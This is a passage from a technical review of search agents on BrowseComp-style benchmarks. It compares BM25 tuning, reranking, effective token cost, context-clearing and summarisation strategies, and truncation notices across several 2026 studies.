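BM25's default settings put it at a disadvantage here. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) reached 74.6% with GPT-5 and a tuned BM25. The earlier GPT-5 run that used Qwen3-Embed-8B scored 73.0% when they regraded it. Their agent, Pi-Serini, also had better tools for browsing results, so tuning may not account for the whole improvement. The table is good evidence that agents benefit from better results, but it doesn't show that embedding search is the only way to get them.

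When Chen and colleagues supplied all the evidence, GPT-4.1 scored the 93.5% reported earlier and Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, eight times its score with search. Qwen3-32B could evidently use the evidence, but when it had to search, it averaged fewer than one search per question. The all-evidence prompts contained no distractors, so GPT-4.1 would probably score below 93.5% with a better search method alone.

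Newer agents that do their own searching have passed that score. In November 2026, Vuong, Pham and colleagues reported in *CORE* that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%. They compared three harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and control what text it receives. All three used the same model and embedding index.

| Harness, with GPT-5.4 | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 pages | BrowseComp-Wikipedia, 6 million | BrowseComp-Plus-CM, 553 million |
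|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 30.2% | 50.9% |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 42.7% | 56.1% |
| CORE | 94.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% |

CORE searches long passages but returns short extracts. It retrieves 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens and reranks them with a ColBERT model. The model's token-by-token scores also show which stretch of each passage matches best, so CORE can extract that stretch with no further model calls. The agent receives ten such extracts per query, each roughly 100 tokens. If one looks promising, the agent can ask for a longer excerpt from the same page. When a later search returns an extract the agent has already received, CORE replaces it with a short reference.

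On BrowseComp-Plus, CORE returned about 3,400 tokens per search to GPT-5.4, compared with 26,300 for the Tongyi harness. With CORE, the agent ran 17 searches instead of 4.5, but its median peak context size was less than half as large.

Vuong and colleagues also tested the parts of CORE separately with the Tongyi-DeepResearch model. Embedding search alone scored 62.6%. Adding reranking and extraction raised the score to 70.8%, and adding the tools for longer excerpts and repeats raised it to 80.1%. The same model scored 79.9% with OpenResearcher, only two questions fewer, so other designs can evidently match CORE's with that model on a small collection.

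CORE's lead over OpenResearcher was larger on the bigger collections, but the tests also used different questions. BrowseComp-Plus-CM has only 57 questions, so the 12-point lead there amounts to a difference of seven questions.

### Reranking inside the loop

Reranking improves the five results an agent gets from each search. Meng and colleagues gave their gpt-oss-20b agent passages retrieved by BM25 and reranked by the cross-encoder monoT5-3B.

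| Candidates reranked | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 61.6% | 31.0 |
| 10 | 63.1% | 66.0% | 29.9 |
| 20 | 67.4% | 70.1% | 29.0 |
| 50 | 68.9% | 71.6% | 27.6 |

The agent finished about 97% of questions both without reranking and with 50 candidates reranked, so most of the gain must have come from better evidence rather than from saved context space. The other agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved from 44.5% to 58.6%.

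Sharifymoghaddam and Lin tested reranking at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The table gives the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b. The same model also did the reranking, always at low effort.

| Agent's effort | No reranking | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.2% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.7% |
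| Medium | 40.4% | 48.7% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| High | 51.2% | 54.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% |

With 50 candidates reranked, the medium-effort agent scored almost seven points higher than the high-effort agent did without reranking, and it ran 10 searches per question instead of 26. The score gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since five repeats of the medium-effort run with 20 candidates averaged 52.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.5 points.

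A much smaller reranker gave most of the benefit. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, reranking 50 candidates with Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. Accuracy was 56.0% when gpt-oss-20b did the reranking itself.

Rerankers can misread an agent's queries because they are trained mostly on ordinary questions, while agents write strings of keywords. One query in Meng and colleagues' logs combined "section 4.1", "radiation", "protein" and "2010". Rank1, a reranker that reasons before it scores, treated "radiation protein" as a single subject and gave an irrelevant passage a score of 0.999.

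Meng and colleagues rewrote each query as a question, using the agent's latest reasoning to infer what it was looking for. For example, a query containing "61,880" and "football attendance" became "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" This raised accuracy from 51.6% to 55.7% with SPLADE-v3 and from 41.7% to 45.9% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, but lowered it from 57.2% to 55.7% with BM25, which suits keyword queries.

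### The cost of reranking and reasoning

Reranking uses tokens too, so Sharifymoghaddam and Lin defined an effective token cost (ETC) to compare the two ways of spending them:

$$\text{ETC} = \text{uncached input} + \alpha \cdot \text{cached input} + \beta \cdot \text{output}$$

Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that hasn't changed since an earlier call, so the server can reuse its previous work. The setting $\alpha$ is the relative cost of a cached token, and $\beta$ is the relative cost of an output token.

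Take the medium-effort agent with 50 candidates, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$. Over all 830 questions, in millions of tokens, the agent used 23.89 of uncached input, 137.93 of cached input and 1.92 of output:

$$23.89 + 0.1 \times 137.93 + 3 \times 1.92 = 43.4$$

The reranker's token counts of 319.38 million, 10.22 million and 35.21 million give an ETC of 426.0 million, which is 91% of the 469 million total. By the same calculation, the high-effort agent without reranking had an ETC of 1,049 million, so reranking seems to give better answers with less than half the ETC.

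But the high-effort figure depends on unusually poor caching. Only 2% of that agent's input came from the cache, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-20b at high effort. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin attribute this to automatic truncation at 128,000 tokens, which changes the start of the prompt. That can't be the main reason, since the agent's input averaged only about 46,000 tokens per call. A shortage of cache memory is more plausible, because the test ran 32 questions at once. The last row of the next table gives the high-effort agent's cost if 95% of its input had been cached.

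| gpt-oss-120b setup | Accuracy | ETC in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, 20 candidates | 54.0% | 149 |
| Medium effort, 50 candidates | 58.0% | 469 |
| High effort, no reranking | 51.2% | 1,049 |
| High effort, no reranking, 95% cached | 51.2% | 174 |

With normal caching, reranking 50 candidates would therefore cost 2.7 times as much as high effort alone. Reranking 20 would still be slightly cheaper and slightly more accurate than high effort, so it is the safer choice when cached tokens are cheap. The gpt-oss-20b results show the same pattern without any correction. At medium effort, the ETC was 193 million with 20 candidates reranked and 583 million with 50, compared with 241 million for high effort without reranking.

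The time measurements need similar care. The figures are seconds per question for gpt-oss-120b.

| Agent's effort | No reranking | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 60.0 |
| High | 184.7 | 175.8 | 168.3 | 150.7 |

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin divided the total running time by the number of completed questions, so with 32 questions running at once, a user would wait much longer than these figures suggest. Reranking made the high-effort agent faster, partly because the agent searched less, but the reranked runs also had a second GPU. Poor caching must have slowed all the high-effort runs. At medium effort, where caching worked, reranking 20 candidates nearly doubled the time, and reranking 50 made it almost seven times as long.

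### Losing evidence that the agent has already read

Suppose an agent finds Barlow's name on its fourth search and keeps looking for a second source. By the thirtieth search, the passage with his name may no longer be in the context. Automatic truncation can remove the passage when the context reaches its limit, regardless of what it contains.

Some harnesses deliberately clear old tool results earlier. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the results of the last five steps and replaced older ones with a placeholder naming the tool and query. At 2,560 tokens per search, the context holds at most 12,800 tokens of results after 30 searches, instead of 76,800. The agent keeps all its earlier reasoning, so Barlow's name stays in the context if the agent wrote it down. Otherwise the agent has to open the page again, which it can do without a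 new search.

The effect on BrowseComp-Plus varied widely. AgentIR-4B, in the table, is an embedding model trained for search agents.

| Agent | Search method | Accuracy, all results kept | Accuracy, old results cleared | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | BM25 | 28.9% | 35.5% | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | AgentIR-4B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AgentIR-4B | 63.3% | 73.3% | 74 |
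| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AgentIR-4B | 72.5% | 76.2% | 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AgentIR-4B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | AgentIR-4B | 80.5% | 84.3% | 58 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | AgentIR-4B | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48 |

Clearing old search results makes room for more searches. Zhang and colleagues found that the models paid little attention to old results and rarely reopened pages from the middle of a run, so removing them usually did little harm. They conclude that clearing helps most when a model of middling ability gets good search results, and that the gain shrinks sharply for the strongest agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, which gained 3.8 points, doesn't fit that pattern well. On GAIA, a test that uses the live web, clearing lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 72.8% to 68.0%. The published percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so this is a loss of five correct answers.

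Clearing old results can also raise the cost of a step, because each time the harness replaces one, the server has to reprocess everything after it. At the thirtieth search, the server would process 12,800 tokens of results at full price. If the harness kept all 30 sets, the server would process 2,560 new tokens and 74,240 cached ones, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ cost as much as 9,984 uncached tokens. On these figures, clearing saves money per step only after the 41st search. Clearing many results at once, less often, would avoid most of the extra cost.

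A harsher policy, usually called "discard-all", removes the whole search history once the context reaches a threshold. The evaluation in *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred language model, used it on BrowseComp with a threshold of 95,000 tokens. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent restarts with only the original question and a short task description, which raised its accuracy by 10.6 points on the English version of BrowseComp and by 9.6 on the Chinese one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) uses the same name for a variant that keeps the latest tool result.

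According to *QuarkMedSearch*, an agent often fills its context because it chose a bad plan early on, so deleting all the evidence and restarting improves the answers by giving it a second attempt. If 30% of runs fill the context and a third of those succeed after a restart, accuracy rises by ten points even if the first attempt contributed nothing. Restarting should help less on questions whose evidence takes a long time to collect. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test with longer chains of reasoning, discarding everything and checking the final answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.8 points, to 16.8%, compared with a gain of 14.0 points on BrowseComp.

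Summarising, also called compaction, is a compromise between keeping the history and deleting it. In *RECAP* (2026), the new context contains the original task, a summary of the work so far and the last few steps. The prompt attributes the earlier work to "another agent" and includes an instruction to build on it. A summary can preserve Barlow's name in a few tokens, but it can lose other details, like the summaries of stored conversations described earlier.

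*Traverse* (2026) lets the agent decide when to summarise and start again, and the harness reports the current token count after every tool call. The agent can read the stored summary in detail later. Deciding what to drop is hardest at the beginning of a search, when the agent doesn't yet know which leads matter. *LongSeeker* (2026) trained an agent to manage its own context and found that the agent kept more text at that stage.

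Leading models also rely on summaries for long searches. According to Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.8% on BrowseComp with compaction at 200,000 tokens and a total budget of 10 million tokens. The hardest questions therefore still require this kind of management, even with a window of a million tokens.

### Telling the agent that text is missing

An agent that doesn't know that text is missing has no reason to look for it. In October 2026, Kumar examined what coding agents did after a tool shortened its output. Of 56,164 tool results, 518 carried a truncation notice, and 468 of those notices included guidance, such as advice to narrow the search with a particular command. The agent's next action was a narrower query after 76.9% of the notices with guidance and 44.0% of the 50 without it.

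The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two kinds of truncation notice came from different agent programs, so other differences between the programs could explain part of it. Kumar also didn't check whether the narrower queries recovered the missing text. Agents that search the web may respond differently.

Adding guidance takes only a few tokens, so it is worth trying despite the weak evidence. A notice on the railway history could give the number of tokens shown, the full length of the page and the tool that opens the rest. Placeholders for cleared results can also name the page and explain how to reopen it.

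### Whether capable agents still need good ranking

A capable agent can rewrite a failed query, follow a clue to another page and try again, so it might need less help from the ranking. Hsu and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this view. Pi-Serini reached 83.1% on BrowseComp-Plus using GPT-5.5 and BM25, with no reranker. Each search stores a list of 1,000 documents but shows the agent excerpts from only the top five. The agent can browse further down the list or open a document.

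Over a whole run, these lists contained 94.7% of the evidence documents. Excerpts from 73.6% of the evidence documents appeared in the agent's context, and the agent opened or cited 58.9%. The 94.7% is less impressive given that 13.5 searches with 1,000 results each can cover up to 13% of the collection.

The gap between the first two figures is a ranking problem. When Hsu and colleagues lengthened the stored list from five documents to 1,000 with GPT-5.4, the share of evidence in the lists rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the agent never exceeded 74.7%. The agents had a tool for browsing further down a list but used it less than once per question on average, so they saw little of the evidence below the top five.

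Hsu and colleagues also found that tuning BM25 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on a sample of 100 questions. Tuning changes only how BM25 scores and orders the documents. Pi-Serini's results show that a capable agent can do well without embedding search or a reranker but still needs the documents to be well ordered.

Not all capable models reformulate queries well. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% in Pi-Serini and ran half as many searches as GPT-5.5. Hsu and colleagues found that it often kept searching for details about a wrong guess, while GPT-5.5 tended to drop wrong guesses and return to the original clues.

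Two sets of experiments show no clear decline in the benefit of better ranking as agents become stronger. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin found that reranking 50 candidates added 14.5 points for gpt-oss-120b at low effort, 17.5 at medium and 12.2 at high. For gpt-oss-20b, the gain grew from 8.4 to 14.6 points as effort increased. Chen and colleagues found that the better search method removed 32% of GPT-5's errors and 24% of GPT-4.1's.

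In a more recent comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% in Pi-Serini and 94.9% in CORE, which reranks every search. The studies differed in more than ranking, since Pi-Serini blocked the agent's tools after 210 seconds and the two used different graders. On BrowseComp-Plus, CORE only narrowly beat OpenResearcher, which used the same embedding index without a reranker. This suggests that a strong model can mostly compensate for the lack of a reranker on a small collection.

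The controlled reranking experiments used only gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7-Flash as agents. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are stronger, but still weaker than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which none of these studies tested.
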